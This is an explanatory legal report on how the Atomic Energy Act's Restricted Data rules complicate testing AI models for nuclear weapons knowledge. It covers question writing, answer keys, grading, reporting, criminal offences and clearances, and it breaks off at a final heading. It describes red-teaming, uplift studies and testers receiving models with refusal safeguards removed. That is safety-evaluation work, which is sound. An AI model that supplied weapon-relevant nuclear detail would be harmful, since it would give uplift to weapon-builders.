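# Testing AI Models on Nuclear Weapons Knowledge under the Atomic Energy Act

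## Why testing an AI on nuclear weapons knowledge runs into secrecy law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (the Act) is the United States statute that governs nuclear materials, nuclear energy and the secrecy of information about nuclear weapons. It now affects artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies and government agencies have begun to test whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. To judge whether a model's answer would help, a tester needs to know the correct answer, but under the Act that answer may be secret information that the tester is not authorized to have.

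Under the Act, such a secret is called Restricted Data. The term covers roughly any information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the materials that fuel them (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or getting energy from those materials, unless the government has declassified it.

Developers have acknowledged this difficulty. OpenAI wrote in its *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report on its o1 model, that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, and that this limited its ability to assess certain steps of weapons development. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise describes nuclear risk as hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

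### Models and tests

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer, the company or group that trains it, runs the program over a vast body of writing and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts well how a text continues. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model responds, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let the public send in questions, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

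The practical way to learn what a model can explain about nuclear weapons is to question it, because nobody can search its weights for secrets as they would search files. An evaluation does this in a planned way, through fixed questions, open conversation between experts and the model, or an "uplift" study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to others who attempt it without. When experts try to get harmful help from a model, this is called red-teaming. One evaluator may use all of these methods. For example, Amazon (2025) had an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, test its Nova models for nuclear and radiological risk. The firm began with red-teaming on how non-state groups might acquire or use illicit material, then ran prompt tests and uplift studies.

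Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but not what the model could have explained without it. OpenAI therefore gave its nuclear experts a version of o1 without refusal training, and according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers learn the most from these versions, which are also the most likely to produce text that the law might treat as secret.

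### Why nuclear testing differs from biological and chemical testing

Information about pathogens or nerve agents can be as dangerous as information about bombs, and the government keeps some of it secret. But it becomes secret only when an official classifies it under a presidential executive order, which covers information the government owns, produces or controls. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes ordinary classified information as "born in the open", in contrast to nuclear weapons information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, whether it comes from a government laboratory, a private company or an undergraduate working alone. This rule is usually called "born secret". A private physicist who works out a detail of weapon design may therefore have created information that federal law restricts, without ever having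 seen a secret document. Congress has passed no comparable statute for biology or chemistry, so a hazardous protocol worked out by a private biologist is not automatically secret, even though she would be sensible to guard it.

The o1 tests give some idea of the practical effect. OpenAI listed ten evaluations for chemical and biological threats. It wrote questions and detailed marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous agents in national security settings, checked its automatic marker against a biosecurity expert, and had 46 biology experts compare the model's answers with verified answers from human specialists. For radiological and nuclear threats it listed three evaluations, all unclassified. The law explains only part of that gap. OpenAI also says it concentrates on chemical and biological threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry, so it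 would probably have done less nuclear testing anyway. The law does explain the caveat OpenAI attached to its nuclear findings, which has no counterpart in its biological findings.

### Who has the models and who has the answers

Developers have the models, and a few employ or hire nuclear specialists. Outside evaluators such as Nemesys Insights offer testing skill and independence from the developer. Neither group has any general right to see Restricted Data, however expert its staff.

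The Department of Energy and, in part, the military hold that information. The Act gives the department authority over Restricted Data across the government (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, 2018), so the department's rules also bind other agencies that handle it. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the weapons stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Most people with first-hand knowledge of the physics and engineering work at the national laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that these laboratories, best known for developing the atomic bomb, remain central to the American nuclear deterrent. In October 2024, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* directed the department, acting mainly through NNSA, to seek the capability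 to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risk, using Restricted Data where necessary.

The government's general-purpose tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is consistent with an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

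CAISI tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks it will focus on. The examples do not include nuclear weapons, but the page lists the Department of Energy among the agencies the center coordinates with. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments, where cleared staff use computers and premises approved for secret information. CAISI is small, with $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November.

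### One test in five steps

To test whether a model can explain a technical point that would matter to a weapon-builder, a tester has to write a question, hold an answer key, run the model, mark the output and report the result. Secrecy law applies at every step, though its requirements are not always the same.

Writing the test questions requires a specialist. For o1, OpenAI turned to Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and security fellow at MIT, who wrote a set of 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and another of 87 that required expert and tacit knowledge (know-how learned by practice and seldom written down). The specialist must first consider whether a question is itself secret, because a technical question assumes certain facts and a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer. Working only from textbooks and one's own calculations is not a complete defence, because,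 as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes, Restricted Data need not be government data or come from government research.

The author also cannot settle a doubtful case alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether information that private persons in the United States generate outside a government contract is Restricted Data. Neither may delegate the task. Getting such a decision for each item in a set of 222 is hardly practical. A prudent author will more likely avoid anything close to Restricted Data, which probably means fewer questions about weapon design, the subject a tester would most like to cover.

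Secrecy law can also restrict who may hold the answer key. The key to a multiple-choice question is a letter, but the key to an open question is a rubric, a list of the points that a good answer must contain. A useful rubric on a weapons topic is close to a set of correct instructions. If it contains Restricted Data, everyone who sees it needs an access authorization, the personal clearance that the Act requires, and a work-related reason to see it, and they must keep it in a classified environment. Most employees of an AI company lack this clearance, as do most of the academics who might otherwise check the key for mistakes.

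The alternative is an answer key built only from public sources. Any developer can hold one, but it will contain the gaps and errors of the public literature. Where the literature is wrong, a model gains a mark for repeating the error and loses one for giving the correct answer. This seems the most awkward flaw in an unclassified test, since testers most want to catch a model that goes beyond the published record.

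When someone tests a model, the question and the reply exist on every computer that processes them. Unclassified questions can go to the developer's ordinary servers, but for secret ones the developer must let the government run a copy of the model inside a classified environment, as Anthropic did when NNSA tested Claude. Few such environments exist. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA has authorized its first cloud environment for secret and Restricted Data, which it built with Amazon Web Services.

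Both the developer and the agency have something to protect. The developer puts a copy of its model's weights, which may be its most valuable property, on machines that most of its own engineers are not allowed to use. The agency must keep any record of the questions or replies from reaching the company through the routine data that engineers use to find faults. The tests must be repeated because developers release new versions often, and a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

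Software can grade a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but people have to grade conversations. For o1, nine experts in radiological and nuclear matters rated 42 conversations on a four-level risk scale, and further experts reviewed any conversation that the first expert had rated high. Grading raises the legal question of whether the output is secret. How the Atomic Energy Act applies to text written by a machine is unsettled, but graders have to decide where to store the file before lawyers agree on an answer.

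Secrecy also limits how well experts can mark a model's answers. Where public sources don't cover a point, an expert without access to Restricted Data cannot reliably tell a dangerous answer from a confident mistake, and language models make many such mistakes. An expert with access can tell the difference but may not be free to explain the mark. Marking a sentence "correct" confirms it, and that confirmation may be more useful to a weapons programme than the sentence alone, which might have been a guess. OpenAI sensibly screened its nine experts for relevant industry and government experience, but people who once held a clearance keep their duty of secrecy after they leave. They may therefore know that an answer is right and have no lawful way to mark it so.

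The last question is who may be told the results. The developer's engineers want to know which replies were dangerous so that they can train the model not to give them. Executives deciding on a release need less detail, perhaps only a judgement of how serious the risk is. Regulators, auditors and the public want some reason to believe that judgement. But the more detail a report includes, the more secret information it may reveal. An overall score reveals almost nothing about physics, but engineers cannot use it to fix the model, and outsiders who have not seen the questions cannot tell whether a good score reflects a safe model or an easy test.

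In practice, testers have often responded by publishing little. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA's first tests of Claude had found because the findings were sensitive. NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level the company's staff could read. This passed on some of the benefit of secret knowledge without the knowledge itself. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, though the Act's rules on Restricted Data are unlikely to be the main reason, because the center leads on unclassified work. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared.

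## What counts as Restricted Data

Section 11(y) of the Act (42 U.S.C. 2014) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material; or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category under section 142.

The weapons part of the definition covers everything from a design on paper to the armed forces' use of a finished bomb, and it is not limited to American weapons. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter on the history of nuclear secrecy, notes that section 142 lets officials remove information about other countries' nuclear programmes from the category, which implies that such information was in it to begin with.

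"Special nuclear material" means plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched in isotope 233 or 235, and any other material the government adds to the list. Producing it therefore includes enriching uranium and making plutonium in a reactor. Congress had good reason to cover production as well as bomb design. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the first bombs, told a Senate committee in 1945 that obtaining the material had been the hardest task, harder than building the bomb. Uranium ore is not special nuclear material, and officials generally presume information about it is unclassified.

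The definition's words on energy, read literally, cover information about every civilian power station. Engineers can publish freely on ordinary reactors because the government has since declassified much of that information.

Information can meet the definition in section 11(y) without being dangerous, accurate, hard to find or marked as Restricted Data. Under the Act, officials consider harm later, when they decide what they can release. The definition therefore covers much more than the government wants to protect and, on its own, is a poor guide to whether a given sentence is secret.

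### From the 1946 Act to the 1954 Act

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft would have left "basic scientific information" unrestricted and restricted only the related technical information. One witness told senators that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Congress dropped the distinction because the line was too hard to draw, and the final version restricted both. Testers today have much the same problem if they want to ask an AI model about the science of nuclear weapons but not the know-how.

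The 1954 Act reworded the 1946 definition of Restricted Data, but the changes made little difference to what was secret. It added the design of weapons to their manufacture and use, which were already covered. It also replaced "power" with "energy", and "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", mainly to allow for fusion fuels such as tritium.

The more important change was to the test for release. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that then ran nuclear affairs, could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act changed the test to whether publication would create "undue risk", which gives officials more room for judgement and lets them accept some risk. Congress wanted private companies to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly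 countries, so the 1954 Act required the Commission to keep Restricted Data under continuous review. It also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading nuclear knowledge. The Department of Energy has since taken over the Commission's powers to declassify.

### What "born secret" means

The Act never describes Restricted Data as classified, but implies that it is by allowing officials to declassify it. Under the born-secret doctrine, officials may decide whether information fits the definition and may release it, but they do not make it secret.

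The idea that information could be secret from the moment it was created was less strange in 1946 than it is now. The government controlled uranium mining, research and manufacture, so nearly all nuclear information came from inside a secret government programme. Ordinary military technology often began in private firms that hoped to sell it, and it became secret only after someone in government classified it. The doctrine is hardest to apply to people who work alone, because a person without an access authorization can create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

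There is at least one exception. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that information about new ways of separating isotopes becomes classified only partway through a method's development. Under notices that the government published in 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on a new method until it showed reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. The exception did not apply to gaseous diffusion or the gas centrifuge, the established ways of enriching uranium.

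The Department of Energy's regulation, 10 CFR Part 1045, is also hard to reconcile with the doctrine. Under Part 1045, the department presumes that new information meeting the definition is secret until the Director of its Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The Director may classify the information only if its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. But if the Act has already made the information secret, the Director has no such decision to make.

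*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* raised this objection to an earlier version of the regulation and doubted that the Act gives officials so much discretion. One possible answer is that a decision not to classify amounts to immediate declassification, which section 142 permits. That answer is not entirely satisfying, because the regulation gives the power to declassify to a different official. Either way, the practical advice for someone outside government is to treat the information as secret until the department has decided.

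### Categories that are easy to confuse with it

Several other kinds of protected information can appear in the same document as Restricted Data. The table compares the main ones.

| Category | What makes it secret or restricted | Who can release it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | The Act, from the moment of creation | The Energy Department, jointly with the Defense Department for military use of weapons | Anyone, including a private person who worked it out alone |
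| National Security Information | An official's decision under a presidential executive order | Officials acting under the order; some of it becomes public on a set date | Agencies, contractors and the people they clear; the order covers only government information |
| Formerly Restricted Data | The Act at first, then a joint decision by the two departments to move it | The two departments jointly | People who hold it, for whom a military clearance can be enough |
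| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | The Energy Department's authority under section 148 of the Act | The Energy Department | People who hold government information of this kind |

Restricted Data stays restricted, however old it is, until someone in authority decides to release it. If the Energy Department refuses a request to declassify National Security Information, the requester can eventually appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but for Restricted Data the department makes the final administrative decision.

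"Formerly Restricted Data" is still secret, despite its name. It mainly concerns how the armed forces use nuclear weapons, rather than their design. The Energy and Defense Departments move information into this category when they agree that it can be protected like other defence secrets, so military personnel don't need a special nuclear clearance to see it. The departments still cannot share it with another country without a formal agreement. Since 2013 they have also been able to move weapon-design information back into the Restricted Data category. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence have similar powers over information on foreign nuclear programmes, so that intelligence agencies can use it.

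Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information exists because the government came to regret declassifying some nuclear information. Between 1955 and 1978 officials declassified a great deal to encourage nuclear power, and some of it helped other countries towards weapons more than the officials had expected. India's 1974 nuclear explosion added to the concern. At the time, the government had no power to control Restricted Data again after declassifying it. In 1981 Congress added section 148, which lets the department restrict certain declassified information on weapon design, along with facility designs and security measures. A 1983 amendment limited this power to defence programmes. The department may use it only where release could reasonably be expected to make illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

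The regulations under section 148 apply only to government information, and they exempt documents that are already widely available, for example in a public library. A private specialist who writes test questions from library books is therefore unlikely to produce Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, though one who adapts a national laboratory's internal training material might.

### How information leaves the category

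Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2162) requires the government to determine from time to time which Restricted Data it can publish without undue risk, and then to declassify them. If the data relate primarily to the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments must decide together, and the President decides if they disagree.

Under Part 1045, officials deciding whether to keep information secret should consider whether knowledgeable people already know it so widely that classifying it would not be credible, and whether releasing it would help another country or a terrorist group obtain a weapon. They should also weigh harm to American weapons and foreign relations against benefits such as public education, economic growth and cheaper government programmes. They may not keep information secret to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

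Officials record their conclusions in classification guides so that they do not have to repeat this exercise for every document. The guides set out, topic by topic, whether information is classified and at what level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). A trained reviewer, called a Restricted Data Derivative Classifier, compares a document with the guide or with an existing document whose sections carry classification markings. If neither covers the information, the reviewer must refer the question to a higher authority, and the document must have at least the protection required for Secret Restricted Data until the reviewer gets an answer. The department reviews its guides at least every five years.

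The guides would be very useful to someone writing a nuclear test for an AI model, but most such people cannot read them because agencies must limit even the unclassified ones to people with a need to know. Outsiders can read a short list of presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations, under the heading *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* The list names broad areas that officials generally presume to be Restricted Data, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives, even retired ones, and details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material. It also names areas they generally presume to be unclassified, including basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how production processes work. These presumptions are starting points, and officials can depart from them.

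Anyone may propose in writing that the department declassify information, and the proposal must describe that information. People with access to Restricted Data must send their proposals by secure means, but the regulation doesn't require this of members of the public, who may be describing a secret they worked out themselves.

### Private work and public leaks

Part 1045 applies to anyone who generates material that might contain Restricted Data, with or without a government contract. Before releasing such material to the public, they must have the department review it. Until then, they must protect it at the highest level it might need. The regulation does not define how likely it must be that the material contains Restricted Data before these duties apply. Taken literally, the rule requires a private author who drafts a test question that might contain Restricted Data to have secure storage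 for it, which few private authors have, before anyone has decided that the question is secret.

Once the Secretary or Deputy Secretary determines that private information is Restricted Data, the department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice need not give details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. A developer could therefore learn that a determination exists but not what it covers.

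The government used to rely more on informal requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, although it had earlier given them permits for the work, and all four complied. Nobody tested the government's legal power in these cases, so they are little evidence of how far it extends. The government took the one publisher that refused, *The Progressive* magazine, to court in 1979.

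A leak does not declassify Restricted Data. If a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, the department will consider declassifying the information, but until then it remains classified, even if it is on thousands of websites. Under the no-comment rule, a person with access to Restricted Data who sees such information in the open literature must not confirm or expand on its technical accuracy or classification status, because an informed comment can do more damage than the leak.

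The rule applies to people with access, so a physicist who has never held a clearance can call a claim on a web page nonsense, while a cleared colleague reading the same page cannot. The cleared physicist must also submit for review any work of his own that repeats a doubtful passage.

Anyone looking up these rules should check the section numbers, because the Department of Energy rewrote Part 1045 in December 2018. Older works, including *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, cite the version that it issued in 1997 and brought into effect in 1998. In that version the presumptions were in section 1045.15 and the criteria for classifying information in 1045.16. As of July 2026 the main provisions were:

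- 1045.30: definitions
- 1045.60 and 1045.65: leaks and the no-comment rule
- 1045.70 to 1045.80: criteria, prohibitions and presumptions
- 1045.90: privately generated information
- 1045.130(c): combinations of facts

Part 1045 may also now have an expiry date. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, would end the whole part on July 13, 2031 unless the Secretary extends it. The rule was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless the department received significant adverse comments by June 29. The online edition of the department's regulations for July 13 did not list the new section, so it is uncertain whether the change took effect. Expiry would leave the Act's definition of Restricted Data in place but remove the presumptions, the no-comment rule and the requirement for the Secretary's personal decision, which would leave private authors with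 even less guidance.

### The definition applied to four cases

A fact about uranium from a standard physics textbook is very probably safe to use. It may well be "data concerning" weapons or nuclear material in the broad sense of section 11(y), but officials presume that basic science and the ordinary physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium are unclassified. The fact's appearance in a textbook is good evidence that the government has released it, but not proof, because a textbook can repeat a leak.

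Under Part 1045, public facts can also become secret in combination, in two ways. In "association," two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when put together in a particular way, as when a codename on one page and a place on another reveal what happens there. In "compilation," a large number of unclassified items become worth protecting because of how someone has selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. The government argued similarly in the *Progressive* case that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Checking every sentence of a document against public sources therefore doesn't show that the document is unclassified.

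The best-known private bomb design is by John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who set out in 1976 to show that a student could design an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute under the Act. However, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* lists several disputes over private Restricted Data, from the Bethe article to *The Progressive*, and does not include Phillips. The list may be incomplete, so this is only weak evidence against the claim, but it seems best to treat the classification as unconfirmed. Under the born-secret doctrine, the paper could have been Restricted Data when Phillips wrote it, whether or not officials later classified it, because a detailed bomb design falls within the Act's words on weapons.

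Official action is better documented for SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a privately developed way of enriching uranium. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain private information about the process was Restricted Data, the first such decision under the 1998 regulation. Information about producing enriched uranium can therefore be Restricted Data even if it doesn't involve weapon design. The decision covered only "certain" information, so a technology can be partly secret and partly open.

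The date raises the old question of whether private information is secret from birth. If the SILEX information was, the Secretary only confirmed in 2001 what the law had already done. If it became secret because the Secretary signed a document, then the law treats privately generated information much more like ordinary classified information than the doctrine suggests. The exception for new isotope-separation methods may explain this case, since SILEX uses neither diffusion nor centrifuges, but it would not help someone who had worked out a detail of weapon design.

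### Sorting the parts of an AI test

A test question usually carries the least risk of the written materials, because it is written more to elicit information than to supply it. A question about basic science, or about how a production process works in general terms, falls in areas that officials presume to be unclassified. The risk rises with the number of specific facts the question relies on. A large set of questions could also raise the issue of compilation, particularly if the author has chosen them to cover every step towards a weapon, as a thorough tester would want to do.

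A multiple-choice answer key is meaningless without the questions, but together they form a list of statements that someone has certified as true, and the association rule could apply. Storing the questions and the key separately protects against a careless reader, but whoever marks the test needs both. An expert with access who writes the key by choosing between published claims may also breach the no-comment rule.

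The rubric is the part of a test most likely to be Restricted Data, because association and compilation could both apply to it even if each point is public. Part 1045 encourages authors to put secret material in a separate classified addendum. A tester could move the most sensitive marking points into one and leave the rest of the rubric unclassified, provided a marker can still tell a good answer from a bad one with the points that remain.

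The total score is the least likely part to be Restricted Data, because it describes the model rather than a weapon. But if readers also have the questions and the model's replies, a score of 100 percent confirms that every reply was correct, and a score of zero on a true-or-false test reveals the whole key, because readers can reverse each answer. A middling score on a long test reveals far less. Even if a score from a government test is not Restricted Data, an official could classify it as National Security Information if, for example, it showed that a widely available model was unusually helpful to weapon-builders.

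## What the Act forbids, and how a court has read it

A tester who suspects that a rubric contains Restricted Data and shows it to a colleague may be committing a crime under the Atomic Energy Act, depending on who the tester is and what the tester intends or has reason to believe. Sections 224 to 227 contain the main offences. None of them makes it a crime merely to work out Restricted Data or keep it, although Part 1045 requires people to protect it.

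| Section | Who can commit the offence | Forbidden act | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not | Communicating it to anyone, or attempting or conspiring to do so | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison; or a shorter term, a fine of $100,000, or both |
| 224(b) | Anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not | Communicating it to anyone, or attempting or conspiring to do so | Reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Ten years in prison, a fine of $50,000, or both |
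| 225 | Anyone | Acquiring Restricted Data, or attempting or conspiring to do so | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison; or a shorter term, a fine of $100,000, or both |
| 226 | Anyone | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying records or equipment that contain Restricted Data and serve certain nuclear work, such as federally funded research | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison; or a shorter term, a fine of $20,000, or both |
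| 227 | Present and former government staff, contractors, licensees and their employees; also anyone who conspires | Communicating Restricted Data to a person who is not authorized to receive it | Knowledge of, or reason to believe, two things: that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is not authorized | A fine of $12,500 |

Section 224 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies however the speaker got the information and whether or not the listener is a foreigner. Telling a neighbour is an offence if the speaker has the required state of mind. An engineer who gives a design to an ally in order to help it commits the same offence as one who gives it to an enemy. The section covers "information" as well as documents, so it applies to conversations.

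Until 1969, offences under sections 224 to 226 could carry the death penalty. In 1999 Congress raised the fine under section 224(b) from $10,000 to $500,000, five times the new fine for the more serious offence under section 224(a). A year later it reduced the fine to $50,000 and backdated the change, so the $500,000 figure was probably a mistake.

Section 225, on receiving Restricted Data, has no "reason to believe" version, so someone who downloads a leaked design out of curiosity does not commit this offence, though passing the design on might violate section 224. Section 226, on tampering, is unlikely to matter much in AI testing. An engineer who accidentally wiped the records of a secret test would lack the required intent.

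### Intent and "reason to believe"

Except under the conspiracy clause in section 227, an outsider who communicates Restricted Data is liable under these sections only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data in one of those ways. "Reason to believe" is easier for a prosecutor to prove, because it depends on what the person had grounds to expect, not what they hoped for. A physicist who wants to prevent nuclear war could still be liable under it.

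The standard is probably easiest to prove when someone publishes, because foreign governments can read anything published, and hardest to prove when one expert talks to another in private.

Neither standard mentions terrorists. A terrorist group isn't a nation, so the wording doesn't clearly cover someone who helps one attack a third country. A prosecutor could argue that any spread of nuclear weapons injures the United States, or could use other laws. The gap is slightly odd for AI testing, since testers worry a good deal about non-state groups.

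### Staff who join a government test

Section 227, titled *Disclosure of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, makes it easier to convict insiders because it does not require any link to harm. Suppose an engineer from an AI company attends a secret test, sees the model give a correct answer about weapon design, and describes the answer to the company's safety team so that they can train the model to refuse. This is probably not a crime under section 224, since the engineer expects the team to use the information to protect the country. Under section 227, the good motive is irrelevant. If that section covers the engineer, the disclosure is a crime because the engineer has reason to believe that the answer is Restricted Data and that the team is not authorized to hear it.

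Whether section 227 covers an AI company's staff may depend on the terms of the test. An engineer who works under a government contract is clearly covered. But CAISI tests models by voluntary agreement, and a company that signs such an agreement is not obviously a contractor. Section 145 of the Act mentions "arrangements" separately from contracts and licences, whereas section 227 names only contractors and licensees, so a company could argue that its staff fall outside section 227.

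Relying on that argument would be unwise, because section 227 applies to contractors of any federal agency, not just those who do nuclear work. Large AI developers sell their models to the government, so on a literal reading the section already covers their employees, whatever their jobs. It also punishes "whoever conspires" to communicate or receive Restricted Data, a phrase that is not limited to insiders. A safety team that arranged in advance for the engineer to bring back secret answers could therefore also be liable.

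Section 227 also covers former contractors and their former employees, so an engineer who moves to a rival company still must not disclose the secrets. The fine is small, but the Act leaves other criminal laws in force, including the Espionage Act of 1917. Someone who discloses secrets can also expect to lose their access authorization.

A developer would be wise to settle before the test what information its staff may take home. Engineers can safely pass on a written summary that the agency has reviewed and released, but not their own recollections of the test.

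### Prosecutions and injunctions

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) must investigate suspected crimes under the Act, and under the U.S. Code only the Attorney General may bring a case. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 224 to 226, but this extended limit does not apply to section 227.

Prosecutions over Restricted Data are rare. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible limits on AI research, explains that proving a leak in court can reveal more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks administratively. When prosecutors act, they often use the Espionage Act instead of the Atomic Energy Act. In 2008 they charged Ben-Ami Kadish under the Espionage Act with spying for Israel, although the roughly 150 documents he had shared included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

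CSIS describes two cases in which prosecutors did use the Atomic Energy Act. In 1999 they brought 59 counts under both laws against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. He spent 278 days in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to a lesser charge of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. In the other case, Jonathan Toebbe, a naval nuclear engineer with a Q clearance, and his wife Diana tried to sell reactor secrets to Brazil, which told the FBI. They received 19 and 21 years in prison. All three defendants had taken government secrets or helped someone who had, so the cases are a poor guide to how prosecutors would treat a private tester who worked something out alone.

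The government can also try to prevent a disclosure. Under section 232, as printed in the U.S. Code, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) against anyone who "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. The section covers violations of the department's regulations as well as crimes. A court could therefore, but would not have to, issue an injunction against a developer that planned to publish an evaluation without the review that Part 1045 requires, even if prosecutors had no realistic criminal case.

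### Who may receive Restricted Data

Section 145 sets out what the government must do before it gives someone an access authorization. Investigators report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The Department of Energy must then determine that giving the person access will not endanger the common defence and security. The department can rely on another agency's investigation if that agency granted the person a clearance based on it, which may save time for an engineer who already holds a defence clearance. If the investigation raises doubts about the person's loyalty, the FBI takes over the investigation.

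A company that contracts with the department for this kind of work must promise in writing that no employee will see Restricted Data before the checks are complete. The department can make exceptions when doing so is "clearly consistent with the national interest", but a developer could hardly rely on getting one when planning a test.

Section 143, titled *Access to Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, provides a separate route through the military. The Energy Department may allow its cleared staff and contractors to share Restricted Data with members of the armed forces and with employees of the Defense Department's agencies and contractors. The defence agency must certify that the person needs the information for the job and determine, under its own procedures, that access is safe. An AI company with a defence contract might use this route, but only for work the contract involves.

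The U.S. Code's *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities* requires a background check for every employee or contractor's employee at a weapons laboratory who works in or around a place where Restricted Data is present. This could include a developer's technician who works as a laboratory contractor and only installs the computers, without ever reading a secret document.

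Access permits are of almost no use to a private evaluator testing models on weapons knowledge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), usually called Part 725, lets a business apply for Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy. The rules exclude all Top Secret information and everything about the design, manufacture or use of weapons. They also bar foreign citizens and companies not organized under American law from getting permits. A permit only makes the business eligible, and each employee who sees the data still needs an access authorization.

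Part 725 allows access to some data on producing weapons material, but an ordinary AI developer would not meet the conditions for secret data on plutonium production or for data on isotope separation. For the plutonium data, the applicant must be making a substantial effort to develop or run a relevant plant for peaceful purposes, or be supplying substantial technical services to a permit holder that is. For isotope separation, the applicant must show that it could take a significant part in uranium enrichment or use centrifuges, or be supplying services to such a firm. The department can waive requirements where the law allows and the risk is acceptable, but it is unlikely to do so to give test answers to a software company.

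### Sharing with other countries

An American tester may want to work with an allied government's AI specialists. Section 144 allows the President to authorize sharing Restricted Data with another nation, but only for listed purposes and under a formal agreement for cooperation.

The Energy Department can share information on civilian reactors, material production and safety, but not on how to design or build weapons. The Defense Department can share some weapons information, including design information, with military partners for defence planning, training, assessing enemies' capabilities and developing compatible delivery systems. The two departments can also exchange weapons data with a nation that has already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, if the exchange is necessary to improve that nation's weapons. In 1994 Congress added other purposes, including treaty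 verification and the control of nuclear material and weapons. For the military purposes and those added in 1994, the President must determine that sharing will promote the common defence and will not create an unreasonable risk.

Testing AI models is not among the purposes for sharing listed in section 144. Lawyers might fit a joint test under assessing what an enemy could do with nuclear weapons, or under controlling nuclear material, but Congress wrote neither phrase with AI models in mind. Section 144 also allows sharing only with a nation or defence organization, so an agreement between the American and British governments does not give a British engineer at an American company access to the information.

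### Foreign colleagues and unclassified help

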